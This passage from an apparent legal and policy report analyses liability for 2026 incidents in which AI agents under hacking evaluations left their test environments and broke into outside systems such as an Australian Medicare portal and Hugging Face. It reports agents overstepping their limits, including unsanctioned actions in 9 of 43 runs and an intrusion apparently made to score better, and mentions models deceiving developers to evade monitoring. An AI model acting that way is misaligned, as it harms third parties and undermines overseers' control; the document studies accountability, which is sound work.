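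- Article 11 covers conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

OpenAI is not a government body, and no law gave it public authority to collect Australian health statistics. Article 8 is also hard to satisfy, as the International Court of Justice showed in 1986. It found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not attribute their abuses to the United States because it had not had effective control of the operations in which they happened. Nothing public suggests that any American official knew of OpenAI's task, let alone directed it. Nor has the United States government adopted the intrusion as its own, and Bessent's remark suggests that it has not. The break-in is therefore not attributable to the United States.

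AISI, by contrast, is an organ of the British state under Article 4, and Article 7 makes a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority. Its agents' actions in July are therefore much easier to attribute to Britain than the Medicare break-in is to the United States, although there is still an argument over whether software that departs from its instructions acts for anyone. If the actions were attributed to Britain, it would have to argue that they did not breach international law. Britain's position, which its attorney general Jeremy Wright stated in 2018, is that international law has no general rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means, beyond the ban on coercive intervention in its affairs. Many European governments think there is such a rule.

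Under the duty of due diligence, a state can also be responsible for its own failure to restrain a private party. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania liable because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. In an earlier arbitration, Canada had to pay for damage that fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia had caused to farms and forests across the border in Washington State. That case is closer to OpenAI's situation because the polluter was a private company.

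Governments disagree about whether this duty applies to computer networks. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say it does. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general legal obligation, and Britain is similarly doubtful. UN members have agreed on a similarly worded norm, but it is voluntary. Australia says that if a state knows of a wrongful cyber operation from its territory and can stop it, the state should take reasonable steps to do so.

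Australia would struggle to show a breach in June even under the version of the duty it favours. Even OpenAI appears to have discovered the break-in only during its later review, and there is no public sign that the American government knew sooner. The break-in also lasted about an hour, which left no time to stop it.

The harm was also small, and many accounts of the duty apply it only to serious consequences. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said that the agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. Australia could more easily argue that the United States should have supervised such tests before any went wrong. Environmental law supports that idea, since it expects states to assess dangerous projects near their borders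 in advance. But most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the best-known study of international law in cyberspace, rejected a general duty to prevent cyber operations that nobody has yet detected.

From 21 July, the American government knew that an American company had lost control of its agents, and it had the means to demand better containment. If a later test disabled a hospital in Sydney, Washington could no longer say that it had no warning. Australia would still need a court with jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew in the 1980s from the arrangement that let other states sue it at the International Court of Justice without its specific consent. Such a dispute would therefore almost certainly end in negotiation.

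States could agree on a clearer rule. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is liable for damage the object does on the ground, even if the launch was careful and a private company owned the object. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without a finding of fault. A similar treaty on AI tests would let Australia claim compensation from the US government, which would then have a financial reason to inspect its developers. American taxpayers would also have to pay for OpenAI's mistakes, unless the government recovered the money from the company.

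### What Canberra did with the notice

Australia took the matter up with OpenAI. Prime Minister Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained directly to Sam Altman, as Hollingworth reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and objected that it had written to a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the break-in and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts".

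Both complaints are fair, but almost 100 pages of emails and texts show that the Australian government was also slow. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age reports that Services Australia's security team found OpenAI's email of Thursday 10 September in the next day's "daily sweep" of the inbox, but began checking whether the flaw was real only on Monday. The agency's head of information security then gave other technology executives a first warning, and staff worked through the night.

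The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. Gallagher heard on 17 September, according to Newsit's *AI εκτός ελέγχου* (2026), a Greek news report. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email. Government staff also worried in the messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready.

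Some of this is excusable. OpenAI labelled its message a notice of a "security vulnerability", offered reassurance about patient data and sent it to a channel for tips from the public, so it would not have looked like a report of an attack on the state. An agency should also check a claim before alerting a minister. The nine-day delay is harder to defend, especially for the institute that Australia had created to monitor harm from AI. The institute had no power to demand a report from OpenAI, and evidently no arrangement to get one promptly from another part of the government.

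The government was also responsible for the portal itself, an ageing system whose data Gallagher has since asked officials to move to a better-protected site. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that, before the breach, the Department of Home Affairs had told agencies to respond to advanced AI by fixing long-neglected security basics. This does not excuse OpenAI, but it means the Australian public had a complaint against both the company and the government.

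The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a taskforce that reviewed the affair. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that ministers plan a safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models. Ministers intend to bring the new standards to parliament in 2027. The government has kept the full review secret, apparently for national security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how frankly the taskforce examined Canberra's own delay. The federal police said they had not received a formal report of a crime, which seems inconsistent with ministers' public anger.

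### How nuclear insurance divides the bill

If an AI test caused a disaster too large for any company to pay for, the state would probably end up paying, whatever the law said. Japan had made its nuclear operators liable without limit, but required only ¥120 billion of cover for each site. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, claims against the operator, Tepco, ran to trillions of yen. The government put in ¥1 trillion in 2012, took control of the company and lent it far more through a special fund. The best argument for formally making the state an insurer in advance is that it already acts as one without charging companies for the cover.

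American nuclear law has divided such losses into layers since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress passed it because private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies refused to build reactors at that level of protection. The government promised another $500 million. It has since replaced that promise, for commercial plants, with money from the industry:

- *First layer:* each large plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
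- *Second layer:* if damage exceeds that, every reactor's operator in the country pays a share, up to about $166 million per reactor for each accident and at most about $25 million a year.
- *Above both layers:* the industry owes nothing more, and Congress has undertaken to consider what further help is needed.

With about 95 reactors, the second layer comes to roughly $15.8 billion and the total to $16.3 billion. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Congress extended the scheme in 2024 for another 40 years. The largest claim so far, from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, cost insurers about $71 million, well below the first layer's limit.

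The shared layer of nuclear accident insurance gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, because they all pay for one company's accident. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, whose findings also affect what plants pay for insurance. AI developers might monitor one another in the same way, but there are far fewer of them to share the cost. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord had to raise $15.8 billion, each would owe about $2.6 billion. OpenAI or Google could probably pay that, but a new developer with one risky model could not. The other companies might reasonably refuse to share liability for that developer's accidents.

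### Cristian Trout's proposal

In two 2024 papers, Cristian Trout, who researches AI insurance, explained how the nuclear model could apply to AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes that developers of the most advanced models be strictly liable, up to a limit, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would have to insure against these events. Trout expects insurers to act partly like regulators, as they did with nuclear plants, by studying the risk, inspecting their customers and lobbying for stricter rules.

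Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer, not its suppliers or customers. They would not have to argue over who was to blame. Applied literally to AISI's test, however, this rule would make Anthropic pay for a catastrophe that followed from a government's decision to leave internet access open. A statute would need an exception to exclusivity for state testers.

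*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* deals with losses above that limit, up to human extinction, which no private insurer could cover. Trout would have the government insure them and charge every developer a mandatory fee based on its risk. For Larch, the invented developer whose badly closed test environment carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout, the fee would be $50 million, equal to the expected damage that nobody could collect. Larch would therefore pay $5 million for the closed environment, which would remove both the risk and the fee.

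Weil's punitive damages give Larch the same incentive on average, but only if a smaller accident happens first and somebody sues. Trout's fee is due before any accident, and it also cannot bankrupt Larch by surprise or go uncollected because Larch has already failed.

Someone still has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure. Trout would ask experts, including those who work for the developers, and pay them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose experts on average expect 15 per cent of their colleagues to say "1 in 1,000", and 30 per cent do. Those who gave that answer score well because it was twice as common as predicted. In theory, people who sincerely hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others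 do, so experts score best by answering honestly.

The method has the considerable advantage of not requiring a catastrophe to show who was right. But it measures the experts' sincere opinions rather than their accuracy, and they may all be wrong together. It also assumes that they do not coordinate, but perhaps only a few hundred people know enough about a given company's tests, many of them work for companies that want low fees, and they talk to one another.

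### Whether the public would pay for private risk

Critics of Price-Anderson have long called it a subsidy, because operators keep the profits from nuclear power while their liability stops at $16.3 billion. Victims bear any loss above that unless Congress acts to have taxpayers cover it. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at around $22 million per reactor per year, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008. The difference comes mostly from assumptions about very rare accidents, and nobody has enough experience of AI accidents to make a more reliable estimate for AI.

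The objection is even stronger for AI testing. A nuclear plant at least supplies electricity to the people who share its risk. If an American company's agent deletes the medical records of someone in Australia, that person may never use the company's products. A promise of public money could also make developers and their investors less careful, as guarantees have sometimes done with banks.

Trout's answer is the fee, which a developer can lower only by reducing its risk. If the fee were accurate, the company would pay for the danger it creates and receive no subsidy. But governments have a poor record of charging accurate premiums. The US flood insurance programme charged many homeowners too little for decades. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt in 2017, yet the programme still owed the Treasury over $20 billion in 2025. AI developers are fewer and richer than homeowners,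 and a government that regards AI as a race with China would be tempted to keep their fees low.

A further difficulty is that Trout recommends spending the fees on safety research, matching developers' contributions to the projects they find most useful. That could prevent more harm than a reserve fund would, and no reserve could compensate for the worst cases anyway. But without a reserve, compensation after a disaster that people survived would have to come from general taxation.

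The state could reduce that burden by covering only developers that accept its inspectors and by requiring full repayment from any that broke the rules. It could also leave companies to bear the first $10 billion or so of loss, which Weil thinks private insurance can cover. All the known intrusions of 2026 appear to have caused far smaller losses, so a public guarantee above that amount would not have helped their victims.

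## Whether anyone can be said to have intended the act

Legislators wrote hacking laws for people who mean to break in. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google told an agent to enter an outsider's computer, and Anthropic's staff believed Claude had no connection to one. Johnson (2026) observes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face would almost certainly face charges. Whether a company can commit the same crime through its software depends on where courts are willing to look for intention.

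### Intending the entry and intending the damage

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It applies to companies as well as people, and it protects almost any computer connected to the internet, including many abroad. The Act treats whether the defendant intended to enter a computer separately from whether the defendant intended to harm it. The prison terms below are maximums for a first offence. For the damage offences, the five- and ten-year terms apply only if the harm is serious, such as victims losing at least $5,000 in a year.

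| Offence | State of mind about the entry | State of mind about the harm | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, section 1030(a)(2) | Intentional | None needed | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit or the information is worth over $5,000 |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | No entry needed, but the defendant must knowingly send a program or command | Intentional | 10 years |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years |
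| Unintended damage, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | None needed | 1 year |

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that the reckless damage offence could cover the 2026 tests, because a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some route to the internet has arguably disregarded a known risk. They are probably right that this is reckless, but recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the entry itself must still be intentional. The manager at Larch, the invented developer, reads a warning about an open connection and orders the test anyway. She is reckless about everything that follows, but she commits no offence under this provision because she never meant the agent to enter the seed merchant's computer.

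In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the main access offence, and the Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish people who entered a computer by mistake or through carelessness. Under the Justice Department's charging policy, according to Johnson, a prosecutor must also be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Anthropic's staff clearly lacked that awareness, since they thought Claude was attacking a fictional company.

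The victim of an intrusion can also sue under the Act, but only over conduct that amounts to one of its offences, so the victim must prove an intentional entry. The victim must usually also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, which can include the cost of investigating and repairing the intrusion. Hugging Face could almost certainly do that. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a plaintiff might rely on "recklessness or foreseeability", but foreseeability is a negligence concept, and the Act expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. A victim who cannot prove an intentional entry therefore has to rely on state law.

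### The Morris worm

The closest precedent is also an experiment that went out of control. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, to demonstrate how poor network security was. He wanted it to spread without disturbing anyone. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing another, but because owners could make their computers falsely report having one, Morris made it install a new copy one time in seven even when a computer reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reinstall itself, and copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed. A friend helped him send out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them.

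A jury convicted Morris, who received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that "intentionally" applied to the access, not the harm. The offence of unintended damage in the table keeps that rule.

Morris's case rules out several excuses that an AI developer might offer. His research purpose did not help him. He had lost control of the program, but its entry into each machine still counted as his. Nor did it matter that he had not picked each victim, so a developer could not escape liability merely because its agent chose the target.

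But the precedent does not help with the hardest part of the 2026 cases. Morris meant his worm to enter computers on which he had no account, and misjudged only its effect. OpenAI meant its agents to attack machines that it controlled, and misjudged whether they would stay there. If Morris had written his worm for a sealed laboratory network and it had escaped because a colleague left a cable plugged in, it might have done the same damage. But on the appeals court's reasoning he would have been innocent, because he would not have intended to access any outside computers.

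Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia let a claim go ahead over unintended damage from a remote software update. The same distinction applies, since Porsche meant to send the update to the cars. The UK's AI Security Institute comes a little closer to Morris than the companies do, because its staff deliberately put agents on the open internet, but they expected the agents to download tools from public sites, which anyone may do.

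### What employees knew

A company has no mind of its own, so American federal courts attribute its employees' intent to it. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), they have held a company guilty of an offence that an employee, even a fairly junior one, commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The clearest case in AI testing would be an engineer who saw an agent breaking into Hugging Face's systems and let it continue. OpenAI says that it connected its agents with that intrusion only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and nothing public contradicts this.

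Prosecutors could instead try to add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its staff knew. The court worried that companies could otherwise avoid guilt by dividing up information. At OpenAI, prosecutors would combine the warnings that different teams saw between May and July with the decision to resume the evaluations.

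Combining these pieces of knowledge makes the company look much better informed than any one employee may have been, but it does not create an intention to enter Hugging Face, because none of the pieces contains one. Other courts have been wary of this method. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let a jury combine innocent employees' knowledge to find that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

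Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, takes a bolder view. He told Johnson that the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know this could happen, but that this argument would no longer work after a second, third or fourth incident. He considers a later intrusion at least "knowing".

The Model Penal Code, under which a person knowingly causes a result when aware that it is practically certain to follow, gives this some support. In the British institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. If a tester repeated that test unchanged for 20 runs, each with an independent one in five chance of an unsanctioned action, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99 per cent. A tester who had seen the earlier results would have good reason to expect one.

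Courts would still hesitate to treat this as knowledge of a particular crime. A firm that digs a long tunnel can be almost certain that some worker will get hurt, but nobody says it knowingly injures that worker. The comparison is fair for a tester who takes every sensible precaution and accepts the small remaining risk, but much less so for one who repeats a failed test without changing anything, since that person could easily have avoided the result. OpenAI falls somewhere in between, because it tried to fix the problem before restarting. Kajunju's argument also works better for statutes that require knowledge than for the federal access offences, which require intention. He accepts that applying the Act to agents could be complicated.

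### Wilful blindness after earlier escapes

People cannot avoid guilt by deliberately not finding out the facts. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. Under the court's test, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it; recklessness is not enough.

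California's lawsuit makes allegations that point in this direction. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the complaint describes six weeks of warnings that OpenAI missed or ignored before the attack. The Attorney General of California alleges that these included signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. An employee who misses such a warning is at worst careless, whereas one who reads it, suspects that agents are inside someone else's computers and decides not to check has met at least the first condition.

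The second condition, a deliberate step to avoid learning a fact, is harder to meet. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But a company might skip monitoring because it is expensive, because it slows a test down or because nobody has set it up yet, and none of these would meet the condition. A manager's message rejecting a monitoring tool because of what it might reveal would be different, as would evidence that somebody switched off monitoring after the first alerts for that reason. The reports that staff had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests therefore deserve a close look.

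The number of incidents could also mislead. YAC News reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control, far fewer than the 80 or more that the state alleges it admitted. For the July attack, the only incidents that matter are those that somebody at OpenAI knew about before July. An escape that happened in May but that the company discovered only in September is not evidence of what it was deliberately ignoring when it restarted the tests.

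Proof of wilful blindness would also be insufficient under the federal access offences, because it can substitute for proof of knowledge but not of purpose. It could help a prosecutor more under California's section 502, which requires a defendant to act knowingly.

### A tool or an employee

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The substitution makes the conduct easier to judge, but it assumes that a model's written reasoning can be attributed to a company in the way courts have attributed employees' intentions for a century. That point is in dispute, and courts have no practice in making such an attribution.

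The more conventional view treats the agent as a tool. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. The company therefore performed the act and cannot argue that its software acted on its own. On this view, OpenAI entered Hugging Face's servers when its agents did, just as Morris entered each machine that his worm reached.

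Treating the AI agent as a tool does not settle what OpenAI intended, because a tool has no intentions. A man who fires a gun at a target and hits a walker behind a hedge has shot the walker, but whether he committed murder, was careless or was simply unlucky depends on what was in his own mind. A prosecutor therefore has to choose between two theories. If the agent is a tool, its conduct counts as the company's, but its reasoning proves nothing about the company's purpose. If the agent is like an employee, its reasoning might count, but only after a court or legislature has created a new rule. Neither theory would support a conviction that relied on the first to attribute the conduct and the second to attribute the intent.

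The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* objects that something has gone badly wrong if nobody is liable because the person in charge never said "rob a bank". The objection is strong when that person could foresee the robbery. Someone who tells a machine with a history of robberies to get money by any means has accepted that it may commit another. But the objection applies to people who are reckless, and the federal statute, as written, does not make people liable if they were only reckless about the entry.

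Other litigation over agents does not help much with this problem. Zefang Wu (2026), in a commentary published by Harvard's law and technology journal, describes a March 2026 order that stopped the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers. Perplexity wanted its agent to visit Amazon, so the dispute was over permission rather than intention. A later decision in the case suggests that liability under the Act may depend on whether the customer's device or the AI itself contacts the other company's server, according to Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026). That distinction would not protect a developer testing its own agent, because no customer's device is involved.

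### No federal charge so far

By the end of November 2026, there was no public sign of a federal prosecution over any of these tests, and the Justice Department had not announced a decision against one. It still has time to bring charges, because the general statute of limitations for federal crimes is five years.

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. He no longer speaks for the department, but his opinion carries weight because he helped write its policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. That policy protects people who test a system to fix it and take care to avoid harm. It would not naturally cover an agent that entered Hugging Face to get a better score.

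President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues see this as a reason for companies to worry. But an executive order can't remove an element of an offence, such as intent, so it helps prosecutors most against criminals who deliberately use AI agents to break the law.

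State officials have so far preferred other laws. Alabama is investigating OpenAI over consumer protection (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and California's suit relies on unfair competition and nuisance. Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" when he opened his own inquiry in September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Even if he is right, recklessness alone is not enough for a conviction under the federal access offences.

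### Britain's requirement of knowledge

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same result in a different way. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. The intent need not concern any particular computer. This removes one obstacle to finding intent, because the staff who run a hacking test do intend their agents to break into something.

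The requirement of knowledge protects staff who believe that every machine in reach is a dummy, because they do not know that the access is unauthorised. More serious offences extend to recklessness. Section 3, with a maximum of ten years, covers someone who is reckless about impairing a computer. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers someone who recklessly creates a significant risk of serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, even if the damage never happens, and the worst cases can bring a life sentence. Both offences still require the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised, so neither would catch a tester who was only careless about where an agent might go.

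Companies are harder to convict in Britain because, under the rule in *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the guilty mind must normally belong to someone who directs the company. The court held that a shop manager did not qualify. In 2023 Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes by letting a senior manager's guilt count as the company's, and a bill introduced in 2025 proposed extending this change to all offences. Even then, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone senior had the necessary knowledge.

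### Corporate culture in Australia's Criminal Code

Australia comes closest to accepting that a company can be at fault when no single employee is. The obvious offence for the Medicare break-in is section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code, which covers unauthorised access to restricted data and carries up to two years in prison. The defendant must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. A person causes access by conduct that "substantially contributes" to it, which would probably include launching an agent. The offence also applies when the result occurs in Australia, so it would apply even though OpenAI ran the agent from elsewhere.

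Section 12.3 of the Code lets a court attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, even without saying so. Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also do so by showing that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" breaches of the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture here includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices across the company or in the part of it where the activity took place.

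This would give legal weight to accusations like California's about OpenAI's culture. In the California suit, culture mainly helps explain why the company behaved as it did, whereas in an Australian court it could establish a company's fault even if no individual was at fault. For example, a prosecutor might show that a research team routinely saw agents enter places they should not and treated this as a nuisance rather than a reason to stop.

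OpenAI would have two good answers. The first is that the culture must be shown to have led to breaches of the hacking law, and a company can be in a hurry without tolerating hacking. OpenAI had rules against such conduct and trained its models to follow them. The second is that section 12.3 refers to a company permitting "the commission of the offence". If no human committed an offence, OpenAI could argue that its culture had none to permit. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, so there is little case law to show whether that argument would succeed.

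An Australian court is unlikely to decide the question of intent over the Medicare incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent's access broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The first claim goes too far, because the federal police had no formal report of a crime to investigate and so never tested whether the access broke the law.

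The government's review of the affair may lead to a new offence. The departments responsible for justice and home affairs are working with the police on criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the safety rules planned for 2027. One option is a separate offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing such harm. This is still being studied, although some reports present it as settled. The review is unrelated to the Australian task force that OpenAI announced with its apology on 29 September, as described in The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

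Australia's foreign bribery law offers a model for a failure-to-prevent offence. Since 2024 a company has been guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not have to prove what the directors knew. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, compared a capable AI system to a weapon when he said nobody should be able to argue they did not know "the computer was loaded". A similar offence for AI harm would fit his comparison well, because the company would have to show what it had done to check.

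### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In the United States, the most direct attempt to deal with missing intention is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to two groups:

- operators, who would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss;
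- developers, who would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking.

A prosecutor would not have to show in either case that anyone meant the agent to enter an outsider's computer. The operator need only have run the agent knowingly, which every tester does. This would close the gap that lets the Larch manager avoid criminal liability.

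Read literally, the phrase about operators requires the agent to be reckless. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a risk, so a court would again have to decide whether software has a conscious mind. Hawley's own explanation avoids this problem. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Judges should prefer this reading, under which the human operator must be reckless.

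Liability would be both criminal and civil. The existing Act's penalties go up to ten years in prison for a first offence of intentional damage and five for reckless damage. Hawley has said he wants to increase criminal penalties, and Murphy said the heads of large AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time". The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. That power may be the most useful part when an agent escapes, because a judge could act before the next test.

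These terms do not depend on whether a developer has released the agent, so they appear to cover internal testing. A developer that tests its own agent is also its operator. It would struggle to deny that it had reason to know about the agent's abilities, because the purpose of a hacking test is to measure them. The dispute would be over "reasonable safeguards". A developer that removes a model's classifiers can reasonably argue that a sealed test environment is the safeguard, and that the law should not force it to test a weakened model. Congress could clarify that secure containment is enough.

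The bill had not passed by 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Even if it became law, its criminal provisions could not apply to the 2026 intrusions, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them.

### Punishing recklessness or punishing an accident

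A legislature could go further and make it a crime to run a dangerous system recklessly, whether or not it breaks into anything. Reckless driving is already an offence even if the car hits nobody, and the Model Penal Code includes an offence of recklessly risking a catastrophe with explosives, poison gas and similar dangers. The argument for treating AI tests the same way is that any human wrong happens when somebody decides to start the run, given what they know about the agent and the environment. What the agent then finds is partly luck, so a developer whose agent gets into a statistics portal may have been just as reckless as one whose agent gets into a hospital's systems.

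Prosecutors would also have better evidence for such an offence. They could use ordinary emails to establish who approved the test, what warnings that person had read and which precautions they had rejected, without having to interpret a model's written reasoning or decide what kind of thing an agent is.

Critics would reply that the offence would punish people for accidents. After an intrusion, any warning looks obvious, so a jury may treat an engineer who overlooked an alert as one who ignored it. A prison term is a severe punishment for a misjudged test, particularly one meant to protect the public. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute as one event, because they came from materially different control failures. All of them happened in evaluations, with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions.

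This last observation is right, but it is as much an argument for an offence of recklessness as against one, because the offence would distinguish between the cases. If nobody at Anthropic or its evaluator was aware of the open connection, nobody was reckless, however careless they were. The British institute relied on an outdated judgement that internet access was safe, which looks like negligence, although a prosecutor could cite OpenAI's announcement a few days earlier to argue recklessness.

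The objection applies more strongly to the part of the Hawley-Murphy bill that covers developers. Its "had reason to know" standard includes people who should have realised a danger but did not, which is ordinary carelessness. That is an acceptable basis for making a company pay compensation, but a poor one for sending someone to prison. Congress could keep the standard for civil claims and require actual awareness of the risk for criminal charges.

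Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment, the containment they relied on and the people who approved it, because such a record can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. The record would defend only those who acted on it, for example by closing an open route it identified, which would be evidence of care. If they approved the test with the route still open, the record would be close to an admission of recklessness.

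OpenAI's decision to resume tests on 7 July would be the hardest case. Staff knew that agents had escaped and that the next run would again involve agents whose task was to break into computers. But OpenAI can say it believed it had dealt with the problem, so a prosecutor would have to prove that someone who approved the restart doubted this and went ahead anyway.

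## Whether anyone outside can learn of an incident

Nobody can sue, fine or prosecute a developer without knowing that harm occurred and whose software caused it. With an internal system, most of that evidence is in the developer's records. Some people would rely on lawsuits to make testing safe, while others want reporting duties and inspectors first. They disagree partly because they make different guesses about how often outsiders will learn of an incident.

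### Where the news can stop

The developer itself may not notice an incident. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August, after its first search for such cases missed it. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests and reads few of the transcripts can miss an intrusion without trying to hide anything.

Staff may also notice an event without treating it as an incident. OpenAI's engineers saw an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, and in September the company described the Medicare break-in to the Australian government as a "security vulnerability". Such descriptions matter because reporting duties apply to defined kinds of event, and the developer is the first to decide whether an event fits the definition.

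A company that recognises an incident may keep quiet about it. There is little evidence of how often this happens, because outsiders cannot count incidents that stay hidden. Meta confirmed its intrusion only after unnamed people had described it to a reporter.

The company may tell only the victim, who can then claim compensation but may stay silent to keep its customers or reach a settlement. In that case, regulators and other possible victims learn nothing. Data-breach laws help a little, but they normally require the organisation that held the data to report the theft, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed it. Most of these laws also cover only personal information.

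To see how far the new AI statutes fix this, suppose an agent at Larch, the fictional developer, leaves its test environment, enters a furniture maker's server and copies the firm's designs. Nobody is injured. Suppose also that Larch has annual revenue above $500 million and trained the underlying model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so that the strictest duties in each state law apply.

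### California's definition of an incident

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, was the only one of the three state laws in force during the 2026 intrusions. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
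- harm resulting from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

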